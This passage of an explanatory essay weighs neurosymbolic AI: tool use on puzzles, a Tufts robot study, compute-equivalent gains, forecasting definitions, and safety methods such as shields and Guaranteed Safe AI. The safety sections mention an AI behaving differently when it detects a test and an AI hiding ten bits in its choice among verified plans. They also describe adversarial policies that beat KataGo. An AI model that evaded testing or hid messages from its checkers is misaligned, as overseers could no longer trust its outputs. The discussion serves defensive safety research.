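The River Crossing results need more caution. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved versions with 7 to 13 pairs in four out of five attempts. But they say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and those versions would be impossible to solve with those boats. Either they changed the boat size or their checker accepted wrong answers.

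### Whether newer models need the tools less

Companies often publish benchmark scores with and without tools, as xAI did for Grok 4 in 2025. These comparisons are less informative than the puzzle results because the tools typically include web search as well as code, so a higher score might come from looking up a fact.

Recent models still have trouble with long, exact procedures on their own. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The study appeared in April 2026, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the results don't show how well today's best models would do.

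*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tries to identify when a model should hand work to a tool. Across twelve AI systems and eight kinds of task, it found that accuracy collapsed after roughly 19 to 31 exact steps, while systems with tools were far more reliable. More training didn't remove the limit. On the paper's fitted curve, accuracy falls to 95% at 2.4 steps and to 50% at about 20.

These numbers can't apply to every task. DeepSeek-R1 solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, in all five of Song and colleagues' direct attempts. The puzzle has a very regular pattern, so each move may be easier for a model than a step in a less familiar procedure. Checking exact work with a tool is still sensible, but a developer shouldn't assume that 15 steps are safe or that 40 will fail.

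None of this directly measures whether the gap is growing or shrinking. For a puzzle of fixed size, the gap should shrink as models improve, because a system that already solves the puzzle every time with Python can't get any better. At seven disks, DeepSeek-R1 had already closed the gap, while Qwen 3 failed every direct attempt. But the gap reappears on larger puzzles. By the formula above, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per move increases the length a model can complete half the time from 69 moves to 693, which is only about three more disks. Better models can therefore carry out longer exact procedures without a tool, but they still need one beyond some length.

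### The Tufts robot study

In the puzzle experiments, the models only had to write down their moves. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, used a simulated robot arm and a version of the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks for disks and marked areas for pegs. It compared a hybrid system with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

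The hybrid uses a conventional planner to work out the sequence of moves. A neural network finds the blocks in images from two cameras, a second learned program estimates their positions, and small neural controllers carry out each move. The hybrid was trained on 50 stacking demonstrations, none of which showed the whole puzzle being solved.

They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games, and tested two versions. The end-to-end version received a single command, "Play Towers of Hanoi". The planner-guided version received one instruction at a time, such as picking up the red block, from a plan that was always optimal. The results are averages over 50 attempts.

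| Measure | π0, end to end | π0, planner-guided | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The three-block results don't support very well Marcus's reading of the study as a conceptual replication of Apple's result and a success for symbolic planning. The planner-guided version of π0 had a perfect plan but never completed the puzzle, so planning can't have been its problem. Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to errors in physical movement, such as missing a block and then failing to grasp it on later tries.

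The hybrid's higher success rate on single moves is enough to explain most of its advantage, without any difference in planning. Three blocks take seven moves. If the end-to-end version succeeds at each move 87% of the time, it should complete all seven about 38% of the time, close to the actual 34%. At 99% per move, the hybrid should complete all seven about 93% of the time, close to the actual 95%.

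The results with four blocks are better evidence of a failure to generalise. The four-block puzzle takes 15 moves, so the end-to-end version's accuracy on single moves would predict a success rate of about 12%, but it scored zero. It tended to start the three-block solution it had seen in training. But the planner-guided version made the same mistake even when it received the correct instruction, which suggests that it was repeating a learned movement instead of following the instruction.

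π0 may have been at a disadvantage because the standard training software converted the movement data from absolute to relative positions, although the data were already relative. Duggan and colleagues kept this setting but report that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

Duggan and colleagues also tested planning on its own. They showed three models pictures of the starting and goal positions and asked for a list of moves. GPT-5 gave an optimal plan in 84% of 50 trials and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never gave a valid plan. They conclude that such models aren't reliable planners. That is reasonable for a robot that has to work every time, but the 84% result is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that language models can't plan. Asking GPT-5 to write a planning program might have removed many of the errors, but they didn't test this.

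### Where the energy saving comes from

The figure of nearly two orders of magnitude refers to training. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while adapting π0 took about 40 hours and 80 times as much energy. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives the hybrid's training energy as 1% of the VLA's. Neither figure includes the energy π0's developers used to train the original model. Including it would widen the gap, but π0 can also learn many other tasks, so it wouldn't be fair to attribute all of that energy to this puzzle.

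In use, the hybrid consumed about 10 times less energy than π0 per attempt on three blocks. Per successful attempt, it consumed about 27 times less, because π0 failed so often. These figures apply only if the hybrid runs on a computer without a graphics card. Duggan and colleagues measured 19.4 watts for the hybrid, excluding the graphics card, which drew about 25 watts when idle. Including it would cut the saving per attempt to about fourfold.

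### What the planner was told in advance

The hybrid learned the rules of the Tower of Hanoi from demonstrations, without anyone writing them in, by a method described in Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. Each demonstration links the states of the blocks before and after a move. A person labels the type of move and compares pictures to decide which states are the same. This produces a map of states and the moves between them, and a logic solver searches for the simplest set of rules that would generate the map.

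A person supplied the planner with information about which arrangements were the same and which differences mattered, whereas π0 had to learn this from images. That is less help than a hand-written rulebook, but still a lot. The method also assumes that the map is complete and free of errors, so it treats any missing move as impossible. This is presumably how the planner learned not to put a larger block on a smaller one. If the person had forgotten to demonstrate a legal move, the planner could have learned a false rule.

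The designers also made the controllers' task easier by giving each one only the positions of the relevant blocks, measured from the robot's gripper. The controllers therefore didn't have to learn to ignore the other blocks or to handle every position on the table separately. These input choices may have mattered more than the planner, since most of the three-block advantage came from better movements, but the study didn't test the hybrid without these choices. At the start of each task, the system also received the starting and goal states in a form the planner could use.

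Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out what each task needs. Later work has moved some way towards that. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model searches a simulated home for the facts a task requires and records them for a symbolic planner. The system completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of tasks on two benchmarks, and a small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one working alone. The planner still needs a separate description of what each action does.

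*SkipVLA* (2026) keeps the VLA but uses classical planning to skip some of its steps. In three pick-and-place tasks on real robots, this improved the success rates of two VLAs and cut the energy used per successful trial by an average of 29% for one and 52% for the other. These savings are much smaller than the tenfold saving in the Tufts simulation, but they were measured on physical robots that still use a general model for part of the work.

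## What the label changes in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts that mention "deep learning" or "scaling" are often ambiguous, because the words can refer to a network alone or to the network and everything built around it. For example, a prediction that language models would stay bad at long exact procedures was correct for DeepSeek-R1 when it worked through the Tower of Hanoi by itself, but incorrect when it could use Python. The choice of meaning can affect how a forecasting question resolves, which trend a forecaster extends and who gets credit afterwards.

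### A question about the first AGI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asked *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In October 2024, the median answer from 267 forecasters was 95%, but the mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have been much less confident. For example, the mean would be about that if one forecaster in seven said 20% and the rest said 95%. The doubters may have expected a different technology or read "based on deep learning" more strictly.

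Suppose the first AGI is a language model that searches through possible steps and uses Lean to reject invalid proofs. It is almost certainly "based on deep learning" if the phrase means that deep learning supplies the main ingredient. It isn't if gradient descent has to train every part that affects the output, since gradient descent trains neither Lean nor the search. The ordinary meaning of the phrase favours counting it. A system like AlphaGo, in which the search controls the overall process, would be harder to judge.

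On the ordinary reading, we can't tell from the 95% whether forecasters expect a hybrid, because someone who shares Marcus's views could also answer 95%. To separate his position from Lampinen's, we would have to specify in the question which outside programs the system may use, or ask how well it performs without them.

### Forecasting from training compute

Many forecasts extrapolate training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimates how much training compute a transformative AI system would need and when a developer could obtain it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* ran this model with some inputs from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, who took part in a 2022 tournament. The model then gave about a 3% chance that the required compute would be attainable by 2030, compared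 with about 8% in Cotra's original forecast.

This approach works best if training compute is the main thing that changes between generations of AI. That was less true by 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Developers can also use more computation each time a model runs, by having it write a longer chain of thought or search through more candidate answers. A forecaster who tracks only training compute will miss the resulting improvements.

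### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well one kind of computation can replace the other. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and had 2,800 saved versions of them play one another. Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games.

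Jones then varied the size of the search during play, from a single position to 512 positions per move. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the compute used in play by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

The rate implies that strength stays the same as long as S × T^1.18 does, where T is training compute and S is search compute. The exponent is log 15 ÷ log 10. For a program that searches 64 positions per move, the conversion is as follows.

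| Training compute | Positions searched for the same strength |
|---|---|
| One quarter | About 330 |
| Original amount | 64 |
| 10 times | About 4 |
| 34 times | 1 |

These figures hold only if every position takes the same amount of computation to evaluate. A larger network would need more computation per position, so it would have to evaluate even fewer positions to save the same amount.

Whether longer training or search is the better choice depends on how much people use the program. Suppose training takes a million units of compute and each move takes one unit. Training ten times as long uses nine million more units and saves about 0.93 units per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 9.6 million moves.

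On the broad view, the program is neurosymbolic when it searches 64 positions but just a network choosing a move when it searches one. Jones's results show a gradual trade-off between the network and the search, with no sudden jump where the search disappears. If this held for more general systems, whether the first AGI was a hybrid might depend on which design was cheaper at the time and provide little evidence about whether networks had reached a fundamental limit.

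There are good reasons not to apply the rate of 15 to language models. Hex on a small board has simple rules and a known standard of perfect play, and AlphaZero's training compute includes a great deal of search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. This finding supports the smooth relationship between training compute and strength, but not this exchange rate, even for other games.

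### What tools and scaffolding are worth

For language models, the closest equivalent is the "compute-equivalent gain". *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare many kinds of improvement. If a model trained with compute C and given a tool performs as well as a model trained with compute C′ without the tool, the gain is C′/C.

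Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. On those tests, the gain from tool use was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Tool use brought no significant gain on translation, even though Toolformer could call a translation system.

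Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments, so most of the figures are rough lower bounds.

| Addition | Gain in equivalent training compute | Compute per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | About the same |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | About the same |
| Writing out the reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
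| Agent with a tree search (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Second model choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

One can convert a gain into time by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the annual growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, a 2025 analysis, put that growth at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 10 equals about 20 months of growth, and a gain of 20 about 26 months. The conversion applies only to the task tested, because training GPT-3 with 20 times as much compute would have improved it at many tasks, while giving it a calculator would mostly have improved its arithmetic.

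The measure also fails when a bare model can't do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues mention an agent that used GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment. Without the equipment, a language model couldn't synthesise a chemical however much it was trained, so the gain can't be given a meaningful number.

The size of these gains doesn't depend on whether an addition is symbolic. A calculator is symbolic, but the second model that chooses among 100 answers is a neural network, and writing out the reasoning adds no new component. Several of the gains in the table came from more neural computation, so symbolic methods can't be credited with all of them.

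Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared ordinary language models from 2024 and 2025 with versions trained to reason at length before answering. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as GPT-4o would have with nine times as much training compute. Across models and tests, the gain was typically equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in training compute, and ranged from 1 to 100. The models answered without a solver or a code interpreter, so the gain came from more training and longer answers, and it was as large as many of the gains from tools.

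Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extra computation during use. It estimated this split by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched off, though the two may not have been exactly the same model before the reasoning training. Even with extended reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much, so some of the half credited to training probably came from longer answers too. This split matters more to a forecaster than the label does, because a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

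### Whether the harness still matters in 2026

The figures from 2023 mostly describe weak models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) studied what a harness adds to strong ones in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They had language models work on machine learning competitions and compared the results with human entries. In the simplest setup, the model wrote a whole program in a chat, and the harness ran it and sent back any error message. In another, the model could open files, run code and fix mistakes by itself during a single session. Switching from the first setup to the second brought by far the largest improvement they measured.

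More elaborate additions brought little improvement. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four search rules for deciding whether to start afresh and, if not, which earlier solution to improve. After 24 hours, the largest average difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points, which could be due to chance. A single long session in which the model planned its own work won medals more often than any of the four. Running three such sessions in parallel did not significantly improve the results. When the three could also send one another messages, the medal rate was 33%, compared with 56% for one session alone.

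The single session also matched or beat four published harnesses with every frontier model tested. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one harness had a better average, though the difference could again be chance. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models to work as coding agents replaces much of the structure that developers used to build by hand, and liken this to Sutton's bitter lesson. However, the competitions all have a clear score, and variation between runs could hide a small benefit from a harness.

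Both setups in the study's main comparison are hybrids, since a Python interpreter runs the code in each. The change was to let the model, rather than the harness, decide when to run code and what to look at. The broad label "neurosymbolic" therefore applies equally to both setups, although the improvement from one to the other was the largest in the study. A description of how the parts connect would at least record the difference.

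*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general scaffolding, such as access to files and a command line, from scaffolding that developers write for one kind of task. Its results are consistent with stronger models increasingly building the task-specific scaffolding themselves. If they do, an agent could depend heavily on symbolic software even as its developers supply less and less of it.

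Networks may not always be able to absorb what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch to reproduce the work of a model inside a harness. The tasks were matching nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. The trained models performed worse than the originals, and changing the training data, example format or training length didn't close the gap. These are small, controlled experiments, so they don't show that frontier models face the same limit.

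A harness can also affect cost without affecting whether a system succeeds. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters completed a software task in all seven harnesses tested, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. The exact ratio means little because it comes from only one task, but a difference this large would matter to someone forecasting when agents will be cheap enough for companies to use, and a chart of success rates would not show it.

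### Scoring old predictions

Judgments of Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" can depend heavily on definitions. If the title meant that neural networks would soon stop improving, it was wrong, because NVIDIA's system earned a gold-medal olympiad score without tools, far beyond the language models of 2022. The title was more accurate if it meant that simply training larger networks on more text would bring diminishing returns, since OpenAI got GPT-5 by concentrating on a different stage of training. But that stage also adjusts a deep network's parameters by gradient descent, so it would be odd to count its success as a failure of deep learning.

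Marcus could also mean that networks needed symbolic help to keep improving. The gains from code interpreters support this claim for some tasks, while the olympiad result is evidence against it for others, a difference that a single verdict on the whole essay would hide.

*For the Record*, a forum post from early 2023, is easier to score because it defines its terms. The anonymous author counts a design as deep learning if it has at least millions of randomly initialised parameters, arranged in largely uniform layers and updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. The author makes two predictions about superintelligence, meaning a system so powerful that nobody could dispute it. The weaker is that deep learning will not be enough to create such a system. The stronger is that the first such system will contain no deep learning, not even a few layers for processing images.

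Suppose the first superintelligence is the language model with search and Lean described above. The table shows whether four claims would be true, depending on what counts as deep learning.

| Claim | If only the network counts | If the tools count too |
|---|---|---|
| It will be based on deep learning | Right, on the ordinary reading | Right |
| Deep learning alone is enough | Not settled | Right |
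| Deep learning will not be sufficient | Not settled | Wrong |
| It will contain no deep learning | Wrong | Wrong |

Even on the narrow definition, a hybrid's success doesn't prove that deep learning was insufficient. The developers might have added Lean to save money, and the network might have worked without it. To find out, someone would have to remove Lean and perhaps give the network more computation to compensate, as Jones did with Hex.

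Replies to the post raised much the same problem. One commenter asked how much besides deep learning the weaker prediction allowed, and whether the whole system had to be one network. Another said that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, which would make both predictions false no matter what anyone builds.

The claim that deep learning is enough also needs to be stated precisely. Its supporters could say that one transformer, trained by backpropagation and producing its answers directly, can reach human-level intelligence, but then they couldn't count a chatbot that uses Python as a success. If they allow tools, their prediction is much more likely to come true, but it no longer contradicts what Marcus expects.

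Forecasting questions about what AI can do don't depend on how a system is labelled, but resolving them still takes judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded experts' predictions, from an earlier survey, of when AI would reach 32 milestones and found them about right overall. But it called deciding when AI had first achieved something "hard and subjective". For example, even if a milestone did not require a neural network, a grader would have to decide whether Google DeepMind's silver-medal olympiad score in 2024 counted, since people had translated the problems by hand and the system had taken extra time.

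### What experts meant by scaling

Surveys about methods can be even harder to interpret. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That phrase covers more than large language models, since by 2025 current approaches included code interpreters, search and training on automatically checked answers. People sometimes cite the result as a rejection of large language models anyway.

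LeCun and Marcus could both agree with the majority, though LeCun favors world models and Marcus favors more symbolic components. Someone who thinks current methods need only one more modest improvement could agree too. The result is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling would be enough, but it doesn't favor any of these alternatives. A survey would be more useful if it described a particular system, specified which parts may be scaled up and which may be changed, and had respondents judge whether the system would reach a stated level of performance.

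### Whether the label tells us anything more

There is a strong case that the label adds nothing to a forecast once the details are known. Suppose two forecasters have the same figures for training compute, compute per use, tools and past performance, but one calls the systems neurosymbolic and the other calls them deep learning. Unless they disagree about something else, they should make the same forecast. Measurements of complete systems already include whatever the symbolic parts contribute, so treating the label as further evidence would count that contribution twice.

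The label "neurosymbolic" could help forecasters if it showed what caused a system's progress, because a trend can continue only if its causes do. Giving a model its first code interpreter can produce a large jump, but that gain can't be repeated. Training compute can keep growing for as long as companies can pay for it. Two systems that improved equally fast, one through a single addition and the other through steady growth in compute, might therefore have very different prospects. The label is a poor guide to this difference because symbolic parts can keep improving too. For example, the symbolic engine in AlphaGeometry's successor is over 300 times faster than the original.

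Even neural methods can grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In its 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that if developers kept increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of their total training compute, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only about as fast as that total. Forecasters who expected the early pace to last would have been wrong even though they had classified the models correctly.

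People who say deep learning isn't enough often mean that AGI needs a new idea and must therefore be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes that conclusion, because the wait depends on how big the new idea has to be. The essay lists earlier advances: the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of thought in 2024. If AGI needs one more advance about as big as long chains of thought, the wait could be short.

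The shrinking gaps in this list are weak evidence that ideas now arrive faster, because people can more easily remember recent advances and count smaller ones. Writers also disagree about what counts as a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten treats chains of thought as a landmark, while Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations and unlikely to disrupt the underlying trends in compute.

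A forecaster who thinks AI systems lack some ability can name it. Developers already know how to supply exact calculation, for example. But if the missing ability is learning a new job from a few days' experience, adding a calculator won't help, and the forecaster can't tell from either label how long a solution will take.

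## Whether symbolic parts make a system safer

There is a good argument that symbolic parts matter for safety, although the label may add little to a forecast. Marra and colleagues point out that a program can enforce a rule, while training can only encourage a network to follow it.

A symbolic part can check a network's output without anyone having to understand how the network works. For example, a "shield" blocks an unsafe action before it happens, and a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. If the parts exchange explicit symbols, a person can also read them, see how they led to a decision and correct any that are wrong.

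### How a shield works

Suppose a warehouse robot moves along a strip of floor five squares long, with a drop at the end. At each step, a neural network chooses how many squares the robot moves, but this number can differ from the previous step's by at most one. The robot is on square 2 and has been moving two squares per step, so the network can choose 1, 2 or 3.

| Proposed speed | Lands on square | Squares needed to stop | Stops on square | Shield's decision |
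|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Allow |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Allow |
| 3 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 8 | Block |

A speed of 3 breaks no rule at this step, because square 5 is still floor. But the robot could no longer stop in time, so the shield blocks that speed and substitutes one of the others. This requires a rule (always stay on the floor) and a model of how the robot moves.

Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that software can generate a shield automatically from a rule in this language. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that the shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, however complex the algorithm is. The shield can also work during training, when trial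 and error might damage something, and it improved learning in most of the paper's experiments.

The guarantee holds only if the shield has the robot's correct position and a correct model. If a camera reports square 2 when the robot is on square 3, the shield will allow a speed of 2. The robot will land on square 5 with one more square to travel, and fall. If a wet patch stops the robot from slowing down, even the speed of 2 that the table permits is unsafe.

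Shielding requires an approximate model of unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls this requirement the method's main downside and argues that it is unavoidable. Marra and colleagues add that uncertainty may require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can take far more computation. Many robots also use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images, so the shield depends on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

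A proof checker avoids this problem because its input is already symbolic, though people still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intend.

### When the symbols mean the wrong thing

Explicit symbols can also be misleading. Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network labels what is in the scene, and the rule turns the labels into a decision. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so this mistake, called a reasoning shortcut, never shows up in its decisions.

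Reusing the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency is dangerous because the ambulance then has no reason to stop for pedestrians. A shield with the rule "never drive towards a pedestrian" wouldn't help if it relied on the same network, because the network never detects one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) warns that shortcuts undermine formal verification in the same way when it depends on learned concepts. They also make explanations misleading. The car would report that it stopped for a red light, which accurately describes how it applied the rule but not what was in the street.

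The stopping rule only loosely constrains how the network labels scenes. A scene can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. The network has to label a scene with neither correctly, or the car would stop for no reason. It can give each of the other three scenes any of the three labels that make the car stop, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of labeling the scenes satisfy the rule, but only one is correct.

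Now suppose developers train the network on the ambulance's emergency decisions as well. The ambulance must stop for pedestrians and drive through red lights, which leaves only four ways to read the scenes. All four detect pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they detect a red light when there is also a pedestrian.

The rule in the digit task also allowed too many interpretations, which let the network take the shortcut of calling every image 0. This shortcut fails if the label gives the sum as a number, because the digits assigned to two images of a 4 must then add up to 8. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise attributes the car's problem to ambiguous knowledge.

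How often shortcuts appear therefore varies. They were more common than the intended reading in Manhaeve and colleagues' coin experiment, but networks trained on ordinary digit sums usually learned to read the digits correctly.

Labelling some of the symbols directly is the most dependable remedy. In the coin experiment, ten fuller labels were enough for most runs to learn the intended reading. But this gives up part of the appeal of learning from final answers alone, and someone has to decide which symbols to label. Marra and colleagues describe several alternatives:

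- Pretrained vision-language models can supply the concepts without hand labelling, though they may pass on their own misunderstandings.
- Additional rules can rule out some wrong readings, but they may still leave more than one.
- People can correct individual symbols while the system is running, if the symbols are ones they understand.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) has the more modest aim of making the model less confident about the affected concepts without making its final answers less accurate. The car's model would then have high confidence in the decision to stop but low confidence about whether it had detected a pedestrian or a red light. That uncertainty would warn a developer not to use the same network in an ambulance.

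### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system can apply its rules perfectly and still fail badly. KataGo, a leading Go program, combines a neural network with tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking programs won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although they didn't play Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

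The system can fail this way even when its symbolic part works correctly. The search applies the rules of Go exactly, but the network guides which moves it explores. If the network assigns a high probability of survival to a doomed group of stones, the search may barely explore the moves that capture it. Searching further can correct the mistake if it reaches the capture in time, but in these games it usually didn't.

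Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. A shield wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can write a short rule that separates good Go moves from bad ones. Symbolic rules can guarantee that every move is legal, but the quality of the moves still depends heavily on the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of formal checking, in which developers of high-risk AI would show that the system's effects on the world will stay within agreed limits. The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

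Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough assurance, because testers can miss a serious fault and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The kind of guarantee described in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" needs three components. The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

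| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proven consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Comprehensive rules written in a formal language |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

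The AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, since the guarantee comes from the components around it. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, and the world model might be a set of traffic scenarios. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switches the car to a simpler backup system if they don't.

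The world model can include a range of things people might do, rather than an exact prediction, and the car must then be safe in every case. For example, the model might include the possibility that a pedestrian steps into the road at any moment. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also makes the car more cautious.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 37% with an error rate of 0.1% per step and 90% with an error rate of 0.01%. So even a correct proof gives little assurance over a long period unless the world model is very accurate.

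### Whether the world is too complicated

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

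He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would also require far more data about the body than anyone can collect.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. For viruses, the co-author suggests rejecting any that has a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body.

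This is a good reply to the demand for exact simulation, but the virus example is less convincing. Dickson had pointed out that genetic material can cause harm in more than one way, and a check on how viruses enter cells covers only one of them. Someone would still have to show that the list of dangers was complete.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal hasn't solved the problem, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spend that time working out directly how things could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps only if people can inspect the model, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues rank an opaque simulator so low.

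Recent work on world models gives both sides some support. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors in perception, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a more hopeful view, proposing that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic summary that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure how far such a summary departed from the original. But the paper is a research vision and does not build the combined system.

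Some harms are also hard to specify in software, where there is no biology to model. In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter accepts that a program could come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program won't trigger an unknown bug in another computer on the internet, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

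The co-author accepts a narrower scope for guaranteed safe AI than Dickson attributes to it. The approach wouldn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal safety rule, and it wouldn't give an AI good intentions. The co-author sees more promise in well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. A guarantee might also cover only a short period, as long as a backup controller can still return the system to safety when that period ends.

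A verified answer could still contain a hidden message. If 1,024 plans all pass the check, an AI could use its choice among them to send ten bits of information. One proposed solution is to require a proof that only one answer is possible, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, though, so developers would often have to settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

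### What the funding had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put this approach into practice with *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its output against mathematical safety guarantees.

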